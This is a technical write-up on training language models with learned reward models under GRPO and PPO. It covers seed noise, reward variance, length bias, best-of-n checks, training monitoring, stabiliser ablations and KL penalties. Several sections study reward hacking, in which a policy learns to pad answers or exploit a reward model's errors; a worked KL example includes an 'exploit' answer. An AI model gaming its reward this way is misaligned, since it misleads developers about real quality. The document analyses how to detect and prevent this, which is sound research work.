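### Disagreement between seeds

A developer can find out how much of a reward model's score is due to chance by training several reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds and comparing their scores on the same answers. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show this.

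*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) scored RewardBench answers with ten reward models. The median variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer ranged from 3.8 on Chat to 5.1 on Safety, a standard deviation of about 2 points on the study's 1-to-20 scale. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances of 3 to 14, but its ten-model experiment is so similar that it adds little independent evidence.

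These figures overstate the noise that reaches the policy, because part of the disagreement is a constant offset between the models, which GRPO removes. A better measure is the variance, across the ten models, of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. This averaged 2.37 on Chat and 0.09 on Reasoning, or standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3 points. If the errors are normally distributed and the true average gap between two answers is 1 point, a single reward model would reverse their order about a quarter of the time on Chat and almost never on Reasoning.

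Whether this much noise is a problem depends on how different the policy's answers are. Suppose three reward models, identical except for their seeds, score four answers to one prompt:

| Seed | Scores of answers A, B, C, D | After subtracting the model's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 12, 13 | −3, −2, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 8, 13, 14, 17 | −5, 0, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 7, 10, 11, 16 | −4, −1, 0, 5 |
| Average | | −4, −1, 1, 4 |

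The three models' raw scores for the same answer differ by up to 5 points, but all three rank the answers in the same order. To estimate the noise, we take each entry in the right-hand column, subtract the average below it and square the result. The squares add up to 8, and dividing by 6, which is (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), gives a noise variance of 1.33. The four scores in each row have variances of 8.67, 14 and 14, which average 12.2. Noise therefore makes up about 11% of the differences that the policy learns from.

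Now suppose the policy writes four answers of more similar quality to another prompt, with average scores of −1.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, and the models' scores differ from one another by the same amounts as before. The average variance within a row falls to 1.88, and 71% of it is noise. Under GRPO, the second prompt still affects the policy as strongly as the first.

The remaining 29% is only the part on which the seeds agree, and it still contains any bias they share.

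The ten-model experiments don't show how seed disagreement changes with model size. Wang and colleagues inferred the 7B model's noise from how training behaved, which doesn't separate noise from bias. A direct test would be to train three 72B and three 7B reward models with different seeds and compare the disagreement at each size. By the earlier estimate of 49 accelerator-hours per 72B model and 5 per 7B model, this would take about 160 hours, roughly half as much as one RLHF run of a reasoning policy with the 72B reward model.

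### Spread between the policy's answers

A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still be a poor teacher because it gives them nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why. For one prompt, the direction in which training moves the policy is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

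where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. Each answer pulls the policy towards itself in proportion to how far its score is above average. If all the likely answers score about the same, every $r-\bar r$ is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The order of the scores doesn't help, because a correct ranking with tiny gaps still produces a tiny update.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that holds even if training starts slowly and then speeds up. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the starting policy's answers. Cutting $V$ by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

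They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good answer a very high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. The policy quickly learns the good answer, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

To test the theory, the team used an existing reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies on different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs contained answers sampled from the policy itself, a 2.8B model, and others came from a public dataset. The team also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward model by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. They scaled every reward model to an overall variance of 1, so the variance column shows roughly what share of that variance lies between answers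 to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Variance within prompts | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, only policy answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half policy answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, only dataset answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold, flattened on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

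These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the team built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

In another experiment, the team trained several small policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65 to 91. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score gave the largest spread of rewards for every policy, and training with it increased its own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model's scores were inaccurate. Both this and the PPO experiment suggest testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train.

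GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would undo the flattening if there were no noise. A small spread therefore matters mainly because of noise. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying all rewards by a constant can also amplify noise, though in preliminary tests it didn't change their results. The most useful number for GRPO is therefore probably the share of noise from the worked example, calculated on the policy's own answers.

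They sampled 500 prompts from the training set and had the policy write ten answers to each, which is a reasonable size for such a test. The same 5,000 answers can also serve for the seed comparison and the length and style checks.

### Length, style and the best of n answers

Reward models that agree closely and spread their scores widely may still all favour long answers. A simple check is to measure accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The Alibaba team's early checkpoints would clearly have failed this check.

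Another useful check is how strongly scores rise with length among the policy's answers to the same prompt. Some correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To test whether length or formatting raises the score by itself, a developer can have another language model pad an answer without adding information, or add headings and bullet points, and score both versions. If padding consistently raises the score by more than scores differ between seeds, the policy will probably learn to pad.

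A best-of-$n$ test can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for. The reward model picks its highest-scoring answer out of $n$, and a stronger judge rates that answer. As $n$ grows, the reward model's score for its pick can only rise. If the judge's rating rises too, the reward model is finding better answers, but if the rating starts to fall, the reward model is giving its highest scores to answers that exploit its errors.

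A single set of $N$ answers is enough to draw the whole curve. Sort the answers by the reward model's score, from lowest to highest. If someone draws $n$ of them at random, the answer in position $i$ is the top pick with probability

$$p_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and the point on the curve is the average of the judge's ratings, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose there are four answers, and in order of the reward model's score the judge rates them 5, 6, 8 and 7. The average rating is 6.5 for $n=1$, 7.17 for $n=2$, 7.25 for $n=3$ and 7 for $n=4$. The curve turns down at the end because the reward model's favourite isn't the best answer. With real data, a developer would average such curves over several hundred prompts before reading anything into a small dip.

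Plotting the average length of the picks next to the ratings shows whether the reward model is selecting for length. The judge should also be checked, because it may rate long answers higher too. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score answers from their own base model slightly higher, so a judge from a different model family is safer.

The answers must also differ enough in quality. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies for their best-of-16 test, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the reward model's choice made little difference, so they went back to a weaker policy. A developer whose policy is already strong may need harder prompts.

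Passing this test is weak evidence that a reward model will work well later in a training run. Picking the best of $n$ answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256. Training can move a policy much further. In the PPO experiment, for example, the reward model built on Llama Instruct did best at picking answers but nearly worst when used for training.

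### Choosing the prompts

A reward model that passes these tests on one set of prompts can still fail on another, as happened in NVIDIA's unstable runs on unfamiliar prompts. The effect was milder in the PPO experiment, where two reward models with the right base, but trained on prompts that didn't match those used for PPO, produced policies averaging 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 when the prompts matched. The KL penalty in those runs may have limited the drop, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

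RLHF can use different prompts from those used to train the reward model, as long as they are of the same kind. Razin and colleagues split one dataset, using 80% to train the reward model and the rest for RLHF. This avoids rewarding the policy for resembling answers in the reward model's training data.

It is best to leave out tasks whose answers a program can check, because style doesn't affect the result when a program checks the final answer. NVIDIA's 2-point loss on AIME 2025 from keeping the mathematics prompts is only weak evidence for leaving them out, since it amounts to less than one problem out of 30 and the team doesn't report repeating the run.

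The same recipe did much clearer damage on IFEval, a benchmark of exact instructions such as word limits. After RLHF, the two 8B policies lost about 21 points and the 14B policy lost 12 to 14, depending on which of NVIDIA's figures is used. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to an overlap between the RLHF prompts and the kind of prompts in IFEval, combined with a reward model that favours qualities people like over strict compliance. A later training stage with a rule-based checker more than made up for the loss.

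RewardBench 2 scores, broken down by task, might have revealed this risk. Most reward models score lowest on following exact instructions. The 70B model that scored 95.1 on the original RewardBench picked the right answer in only 41.9% of these cases. The NVIDIA reward model may have had the same weakness, but the team used the original benchmark, which has no such category. Before training, a developer can identify the reward model's weakest categories and remove planned prompts that fall into them.

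In the ten-model experiment, some answers received very consistent scores and others very different ones. This disagreement between seeds can also help identify prompts on which noise outweighs the differences between answers. Removing those prompts should make the updates more reliable.

### What to watch during training

During the run, the developer should track the proxy reward and an independent judge's ratings on a fixed set of prompts. The average reward of each training batch is a poor substitute, because the mix of prompts changes between batches and the reward model may score some prompts higher than others for no good reason. The developer should also record the raw scores, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group, however good or bad the answers are.

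The judge can compare the policy's answers with those of the starting policy, with and without a correction for style. Judging 500 prompts every 50 steps of an 800-step run requires 8,000 comparisons, about 1% of the number of answers the reward model scores. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point drop between two checks could easily be chance.

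**Length** should be recorded separately for the reasoning and the final answer. NVIDIA's reward model normally sees only the answer, so a policy that learns to pad will lengthen the answer first. Shorter outputs can be a good sign. RLHF sharply shortened the 8B policy's reasoning on programming problems while its accuracy improved. The share of outputs that reach the length limit should also be recorded, because the reward model has to score those outputs unfinished.

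**KL divergence** is worth measuring even without a KL penalty, because it indicates how much the reward model's earlier test results still apply. If KL divergence keeps growing while the judge's rating stays flat, the policy is changing without getting better.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. When entropy falls very low, the policy's eight answers to a prompt become almost identical, and GRPO increasingly rewards noise. A sharp rise can mean the text is becoming incoherent. In NVIDIA's programming runs, sampling at a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random, improved accuracy but could also make entropy explode.

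None of these measures has a universal safe limit, and their combinations are more informative than any one of them.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward and judge's rating rise, length is steady | Real improvement | Continue |
| Proxy reward and length rise, style-corrected rating is flat | The policy is learning to pad | Stop and correct the length bias |
| Proxy reward rises, judge's rating falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the best earlier checkpoint |
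| Proxy reward and KL divergence jump within a few steps | The policy may have found answers with extreme scores | Pause and read the highest-scoring answers |
| Entropy nears zero, answers to a prompt look alike | Little useful difference left to learn from | Stop, or add more varied prompts |
| Entropy climbs quickly, judge's rating falls | The run is collapsing | Stop and return to a checkpoint from before the rise |

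A sensible rule is to stop when the judge's style-corrected rating has been below its best value by more than the sampling error for two or three checks in a row. The developer saves a checkpoint at every check and keeps the one with the best rating. That checkpoint will look slightly better than it is, because its rating was partly due to chance, so the final evaluation needs prompts that weren't used to choose it.

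## Adding and removing stabilisers with a 7B and a 72B reward model

NVIDIA's claim that a large reward model makes stabilisers unnecessary rests mainly on five training runs. Wang and colleagues did three with the 7B reward model, adding stabilisers from one run to the next, and two with the 72B reward model, one with every stabiliser and one with none. The 72B model worked about as well without stabilisers as with them. However, they used the two reward models to train different policies and report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the reward model's size.

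### The plain recipe and the three additions

The plain recipe is GRPO with one update per batch, no KL penalty and token-level loss. The policy samples answers at temperature 0.6, each with at most 12,000 tokens including the reasoning. The NVIDIA report gives a batch size of 128 prompts in the main text but 256 in the appendix.

Even this recipe has some protection against collapse. It makes one update per batch, so the policy learns only from answers it has just written, and the team credits this with more stable training. The prompts also come from the reward model's own preference data. A developer who changes either of these can't rely on NVIDIA's result. There can still be good reasons to change them. For example, in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a study of training choices for an 8B model, single updates slowed learning and led to the lowest final score of the variants tested.

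The first addition is a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The next is a sequence-level loss, which changes how much long answers count in the update. Reward shaping normalises the scores within each group and then applies tanh, which squeezes them into the range −1 to 1 so that a single extreme score can't dominate.

### Counting tokens or counting answers

The reward model gives each answer a single score, but the policy writes token by token, so the training algorithm has to weight each token. Suppose the policy writes one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900.

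| | 100-token answer | 900-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the update, token-level loss | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the update, sequence-level loss | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of one token, token-level loss | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Weight of one token, sequence-level loss | 1/200 | 1/1,800 |

For a batch with one 100-token answer and one 900-token answer, token-level loss averages over all 1,000 tokens at once. Sequence-level loss averages within each answer first and then across the two answers, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer.

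For a group of $G$ answers, the two updates are

$$\text{token-level: } \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i} A_i\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{sequence-level: } \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{T_i}\, g_i$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $g_i$ is the change to the policy that makes the answer more probable. The factors in front only scale the whole update for that prompt. What changes its direction is the division by $T_i$, so sequence-level loss acts roughly as if each answer's advantage had shrunk in proportion to its length.

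This matters when a reward model scores longer answers higher. Suppose it gives answers of 100, 500 and 900 tokens scores of 1, 2 and 3, purely because of their length. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With token-level loss, growing from 500 to 900 tokens gains as much as growing from 100 to 500. Dividing by length turns the advantages into −0.0122, 0 and 0.0014, so the gain from the second increase is a ninth of the gain from the first. The policy still has an incentive to write more, but it shrinks as the answers get longer.

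That fits the NVIDIA team's observation that switching to sequence-level loss limited large increases in answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also recommends the switch when answers get longer but accuracy stays flat.

Dividing by length also causes trouble when the long answers are the bad ones. If the 900-token answer scores lowest, its penalty is spread over so many tokens that training does little to shorten such answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both effects in training with right-or-wrong rewards, where dividing by length favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones. Developers of reasoning models therefore usually prefer token-level loss. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither method is fully satisfactory, because token-level loss lets length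 change the balance between good and bad answers, while sequence-level loss gives every answer the same weight regardless of length.

### Three runs with the 7B reward model

The policy in these runs was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, as in the size comparison. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before it collapsed.

| | KL penalty, token-level loss | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping |
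|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the best checkpoint | 350 | 550 | 950 |
| ArenaHard | 46.63 | 48.71 | 50.78 |
| ArenaHard, style control | 43.05 | 46.60 | 45.76 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 50.81 | 50.13 | 50.76 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 47.47 | 47.38 | 47.96 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.58 | 65.99 | 65.05 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.55 | 53.23 | 51.20 |

Switching to sequence-level loss moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 550. The ArenaHard score rose by 2.08 points without style control and by 3.55 with it. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 3.58 to 2.11 points, as one would expect if the switch mainly reduced padding.

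Reward shaping kept the run useful for another 400 steps, but those steps brought little benefit. ArenaHard rose by 2.07 points, while the style-controlled score fell by 0.84 and AIME 2025 fell by 2.03. The gap between the two ArenaHard scores grew to 5.02 points, the widest of the three runs, so the policy's extra gain probably came from style. Shaping may have widened the gap, or the policy may have had longer to learn the reward model's preferences. The table compares the runs at different steps, so scores for all three at step 350 would have helped to separate these explanations.

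All three RLHF runs ended below the policy's scores before RLHF, which *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the report on that model, gives as 69.0 on AIME 2024, 53.6 on AIME 2025 and 51.8 on LiveCodeBench v5. The v6 scores aren't comparable because the two reports use problems from different periods. The losses on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v5 are small, but AIME 2024 fell by 3 to 4.4 points. Evaluation settings may differ a little between the reports, but the stabilisers seem to have kept training going without making the 7B reward model good for the policy's reasoning.

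### Two runs with the 72B reward model

With the 72B reward model, the team used its newer 8B policy after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers). This policy can answer directly or reason first, and the prompts in each batch were split evenly between the two modes.

| | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | No stabilisers, token-level loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the best checkpoint | 500 | 600 |
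| ArenaHard | 90.03 | 91.04 |
| ArenaHard, style control | 89.11 | 89.37 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.59 | 68.46 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 65.66 | 65.86 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.20 | 86.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 73.80 | 75.03 |

The plain run scored slightly higher on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench v5. Its largest leads were 1.23 points on AIME 2025 and 1.01 on ArenaHard, and the ArenaHard lead shrank to 0.26 with style control.

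Both runs improved the policy far more than they differed from each other. Before RLHF, the policy scored 70.0 on ArenaHard, 59.2 on LiveCodeBench v5 and 72.8 on AIME 2025. Both runs added at least 20 points on ArenaHard and about 9 on LiveCodeBench v5. This suggests only that this policy didn't need the stabilisers to get most of the benefit from this reward model.

The report also gives scores for the same 8B policy after the standard RLHF stage, which uses the same plain recipe for about 800 steps. The policy scored 90.1 on ArenaHard, 70.2 on LiveCodeBench v5 and 75.0 on AIME 2025. These scores may come from a separate run or from a later checkpoint of the same run. Either way, two checkpoints from one recipe differ by 0.9 points on ArenaHard and 1.7 on LiveCodeBench v5, about as much as the stabilised and plain runs differ on any benchmark.

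### The missing controls

To show that a larger reward model removes the need for stabilisers, an experiment should train the same policy four times, using each reward model with and without stabilisers. The two tables cover three of these four combinations, across two different policies.

| Stabilisers | 7B reward model, older 7B policy | 72B reward model, newer 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in the tables | Best at step 600 |
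| KL penalty | Best at step 350 | Not in the tables |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | Best at step 550 | Not in the tables |
| All three | Best at step 950 | Best at step 500 |

Every 7B run in the tables had a KL penalty, so the tables don't show what it contributed. Wang and colleagues write that introducing the penalty is an effective way to keep training stable after an early collapse, but they give no figures for a run without it. They report that the whole set of techniques extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps, but the 350-step run already included the penalty, so the improvement must come from sequence-level loss, reward shaping or chance. The penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient a fortieth of the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

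The older policy had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the newer one had not. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, such training often lowers a policy's entropy, which makes GRPO more sensitive to noise in the reward scores. The older policy might therefore have been easier to destabilise, whichever reward model was used. It was also much weaker at general chat, judging by ArenaHard scores of around 50, compared with around 90 for the newer policy, so its answers may have been less like those in the reward model's training data.

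The team did not test the 14B or 32B reward model both with and without stabilisers, so a developer using a 32B model cannot tell from these runs whether it behaves more like the 7B or the 72B model.

The step at which a run reaches its best checkpoint doesn't show how long the run stayed stable, because a run can peak early and then stay flat for a long time. With all three stabilisers, the best checkpoint came at step 950 for the 7B reward model and step 500 for the 72B model, but this doesn't show that the 7B run was more stable. The team doesn't report when, or whether, the two 72B runs collapsed. NVIDIA's final models are better evidence of stability, since they trained on the plain recipe for about 800 steps at 8B and about 900 at 14B.

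### How much could be chance

The AIME scores have a random error because the policy answers differently on each attempt. For 30 problems with 64 attempts each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{30}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{64}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{1920}}$$

where $p_j$ is the chance of solving problem $j$ and $\bar p$ is the average. Near 50% accuracy the limit is 1.14 points, and near 75% it is about 1 point.

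The captions don't state the number of attempts, but it can be inferred from the scores. All six AIME scores from the 7B runs are whole multiples of 1/1,920, as 64 attempts at each of 30 problems would produce. For example, 64.58% is 1,240 correct answers out of 1,920. The stabilised 72B run's scores also fit 64 attempts, but the plain 72B run's scores don't, although they would fit 128.

If each of ArenaHard's 500 prompts is counted as a win or a loss, the standard error is about 2.2 points near a score of 50, as before, and about 1.3 points near 90. The next table combines the standard errors of the two runs in each comparison.

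| Change | Benchmark | Difference | Standard error, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, switching to sequence-level loss | ArenaHard | +2.08 | 3.2 |
| | ArenaHard, style control | +3.55 | 3.1 |
| | AIME 2025 | +0.68 | 1.6 |
| 7B, adding reward shaping | ArenaHard | +2.07 | 3.2 |
| | ArenaHard, style control | −0.84 | 3.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | −2.03 | 1.6 |
| 72B, removing all three | ArenaHard | +1.01 | 1.9 |
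| | ArenaHard, style control | +0.26 | 2.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | +1.23 | 1.4 |

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be convincing, and none of these is close to that large. The standard errors in the table are somewhat too high, because both policies in a comparison answer the same ArenaHard prompts, which cancels some of the error, and because AIME problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves add little randomness. If the policy solved 18 problems 98% of the time, 6 problems 70% of the time and 6 problems 12% of the time, the standard error for the last row would be about 0.9 instead of 1.4, which is still too large for the 1.23-point difference to be convincing.

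Choosing the best checkpoint also distorts the comparison, because a longer run has more chances of a lucky score. All the reported steps are multiples of 50. If the team evaluated every 50 steps, the run that peaked at step 350 had 7 checkpoints by then and the one that peaked at step 950 had 19. If every checkpoint were equally good and each measurement had an independent random error of 2 points, the best of 19 would look about 1 point better than the best of 7. The full set of stabilisers raised ArenaHard by 4.15 points, so selection could account for a noticeable part of that gain.

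The increase from 350 to 950 steps is the most impressive result in the tables. Benchmark error can't easily explain it, but differences between training runs might. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trained reasoning models to use fewer tokens, ran one configuration with two random seeds. One run had cut token use by 59% by step 1,200 and still reached 84.4% accuracy, while the other collapsed midway. In the same study, a larger length penalty on wrong answers didn't always bring collapse sooner.

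Even if NVIDIA's additions had no effect, the lengths of the three runs would fall in the reported order by chance one time in six. I think the additions probably helped, since the improvement is large and the team presumably saw more runs than it published. But we can't tell from one run per setting how many extra steps another developer should expect.

### The same policy with both reward models

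In one way, the comparison of reward model sizes is better evidence than the two tables, because the team used the same older 7B policy throughout. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model, which counts against the idea that the older policy was unstable with every reward model.

The plain 72B run scored 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than a plain 7B run. If that 7B run was one of the three in the table, the 72B run scored roughly 54 to 56, which is 1 to 3 points above the best stabilised 7B run (53.2). The policy started at 53.6, so RLHF with the 72B reward model would have left its mathematics about the same or slightly better.

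The estimate fails if that 7B run had no stabilisers. It would then be the missing plain run, but the report doesn't show whether or when it collapsed, or how it would have compared with a stabilised run at the same step.

### Collapse with accurate rewards

No one seems to have published a replication of NVIDIA's two sets of runs in 2026. But some related experiments test an assumption behind the claim, that accurate rewards are enough to keep training stable.

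*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program checks the answer, so there are no reward model errors. With one update per batch and a KL coefficient of 0.001, both the same as in NVIDIA's 7B runs, the reward still collapsed to zero around step 900. The study attributes such collapses to individual answers with an unusually strong effect on the policy, which a KL penalty on the policy's average movement doesn't prevent.

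*Ring-Zero* (2026) found that removing the KL penalty when training a trillion-parameter reasoning model led to a collapse in entropy and then in reward. During training, a numerical mismatch kept growing between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software assigned to the same tokens. A better reward model wouldn't obviously fix that mismatch. *NebulaExp-8B*, however, found that its 8B policy trained acceptably without the penalty.

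These studies differ too much from RLHF for developers to use them to predict how a 72B reward model will behave. But they show that reward errors are only one cause of collapse, so the stability of a run with a large reward model also depends on the policy, the software and the rest of the training setup.

Among experiments with learned rewards, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to testing size and stabilisers together. In it, a 1B policy learned to write summaries under a protective method that uses three reward models. Enlarging each reward model from 410 million to 1 billion parameters left the win rate at about 6%. A different protective method reached 60% with a single 1B reward model. The choice of method mattered far more than size in this experiment, but both reward model sizes were tiny by current standards.

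NVIDIA's follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, doesn't settle the question either. It used a much larger reward model, but its RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, and even the least stable 7B run in the earlier report was still improving well after that many steps.

### When to add the stabilisers

Wang and colleagues treat the three additions as fixes for runs that become unstable. Waiting for instability before adding them is sensible for a developer who saves checkpoints and watches the run closely, because the developer loses only the steps since the last good checkpoint, and training without the additions involves fewer settings to tune.

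With the 72B reward model, a developer who can't monitor training closely might still reasonably switch on all three stabilisers from the start. Any harm from leaving them on was too small to distinguish from chance, while an unnoticed collapse can waste most of a run. With a small reward model, I would try sequence-level loss first, because it needs no new coefficient and its ArenaHard gain grew after the correction for style, whereas the gain from reward shaping disappeared.

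### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would start every run from the same policy. NVIDIA's 8B policy is a convenient choice because its pre-RLHF checkpoint is public. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used that checkpoint and those from later training stages.

The basic design needs four settings, running each reward model (7B and 72B) with no stabilisers and with all three. Each setting needs at least three seeds. If all three 7B runs without stabilisers collapsed and all three 72B runs without them survived, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 20. Every run should last 1,000 steps unless it collapses, and the team should define collapse beforehand, for example as a style-controlled score that stays 10 points below its best for three checks in a row. Comparing runs at fixed steps would prevent longer runs from gaining an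 advantage by having more checkpoints.

Based on the earlier estimates of 226 and 300 accelerator-hours for 800 steps, these twelve runs would take about 3,900 accelerator-hours with a batch of 128 prompts, or twice that with 256. Adding runs with the 32B reward model, with and without stabilisers, would take about 1,900 more at the smaller batch size and would help find the reward model size at which the plain recipe becomes safe.

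The team could then measure the effect of each stabiliser by removing them one at a time from the full 7B recipe. Three seeds for each version would add nine runs and about 2,500 accelerator-hours. The version without the KL penalty would fill the most obvious gap in NVIDIA's results.

One more test could show whether noise is what destabilises training with a small reward model. The team would add a random error to the 72B model's score for each answer, large enough to lower its accuracy on held-out pairs to the 7B model's level, and run the plain recipe again. If training collapsed, noise alone would be enough to explain the instability. If it stayed stable while the plain 7B runs collapsed, the more likely cause would be a consistent bias, such as the 7B model's preference for long answers. Correcting that bias would then help more than averaging out the noise.

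## Setting a KL penalty: what it prevents and what it does not

NVIDIA's results don't show what the KL penalty contributed to the 7B runs, where its coefficient was 0.001. A little mathematics shows that a coefficient of that size can do very little. Developers add the penalty to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably, and to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as mathematics during RLHF on general chat.

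### The policy that a penalty makes optimal

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

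$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes it zero. This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for single tokens, with the expected later reward, minus later penalties, in place of $r$.

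If the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's average score is $1/\beta$ higher, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $1/(2\beta^2)$.

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 556 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

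Halving the coefficient doubles the gain in score and quadruples the distance. For comparison, picking the best of 16 answers reaches at most 1.8. The last two rows are unrealistic, because no reward model scores any answer hundreds of standard deviations above average. With a coefficient that small, the policy runs out of higher-scoring answers, or the developer ends the run, long before the penalty stops the policy.

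The same formula shows what happens when the reward model makes a mistake. Suppose there are three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers score 0, good ones score 1, and an exploit scores 5 although it is no better than an ordinary answer.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Average true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
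| 2 | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 42% | 49% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 88% | 4.51 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 | 6.9 |

A KL coefficient $\beta$ of about 1 is nearly the best possible here, and half of that works very badly. In general, an answer with reference probability $p$ starts to outweigh average-scoring answers once its score is $\beta\log(1/p)$ higher. For a one-in-a-million answer, that is 6.9 points at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.014 points at $\beta=0.001$.

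Training rarely reaches the optimum, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the result. Brown's team trained 1B policies with PPO and with a newer method derived from this formula. Both did about equally well on the penalised objective, but a language model judge consistently preferred the newer method's answers.

### Penalising the reward or the loss

A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward, giving $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, or add it to the loss as a separate term, as in the GRPO objective. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token.

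The KL divergence of a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as Brown and colleagues note. An average divergence of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to 10 over a 1,000-token answer and 100 over a 10,000-token one. Training software may report either the per-token or the whole-answer figure, so a developer needs to know which one is meant before copying someone else's target.

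With exact calculations, both placements lead to the same optimum, but GRPO's normalisation changes this. If the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation $s$ and leaves the penalty as it is:

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{s}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{s}\big(r-\bar r-\beta s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

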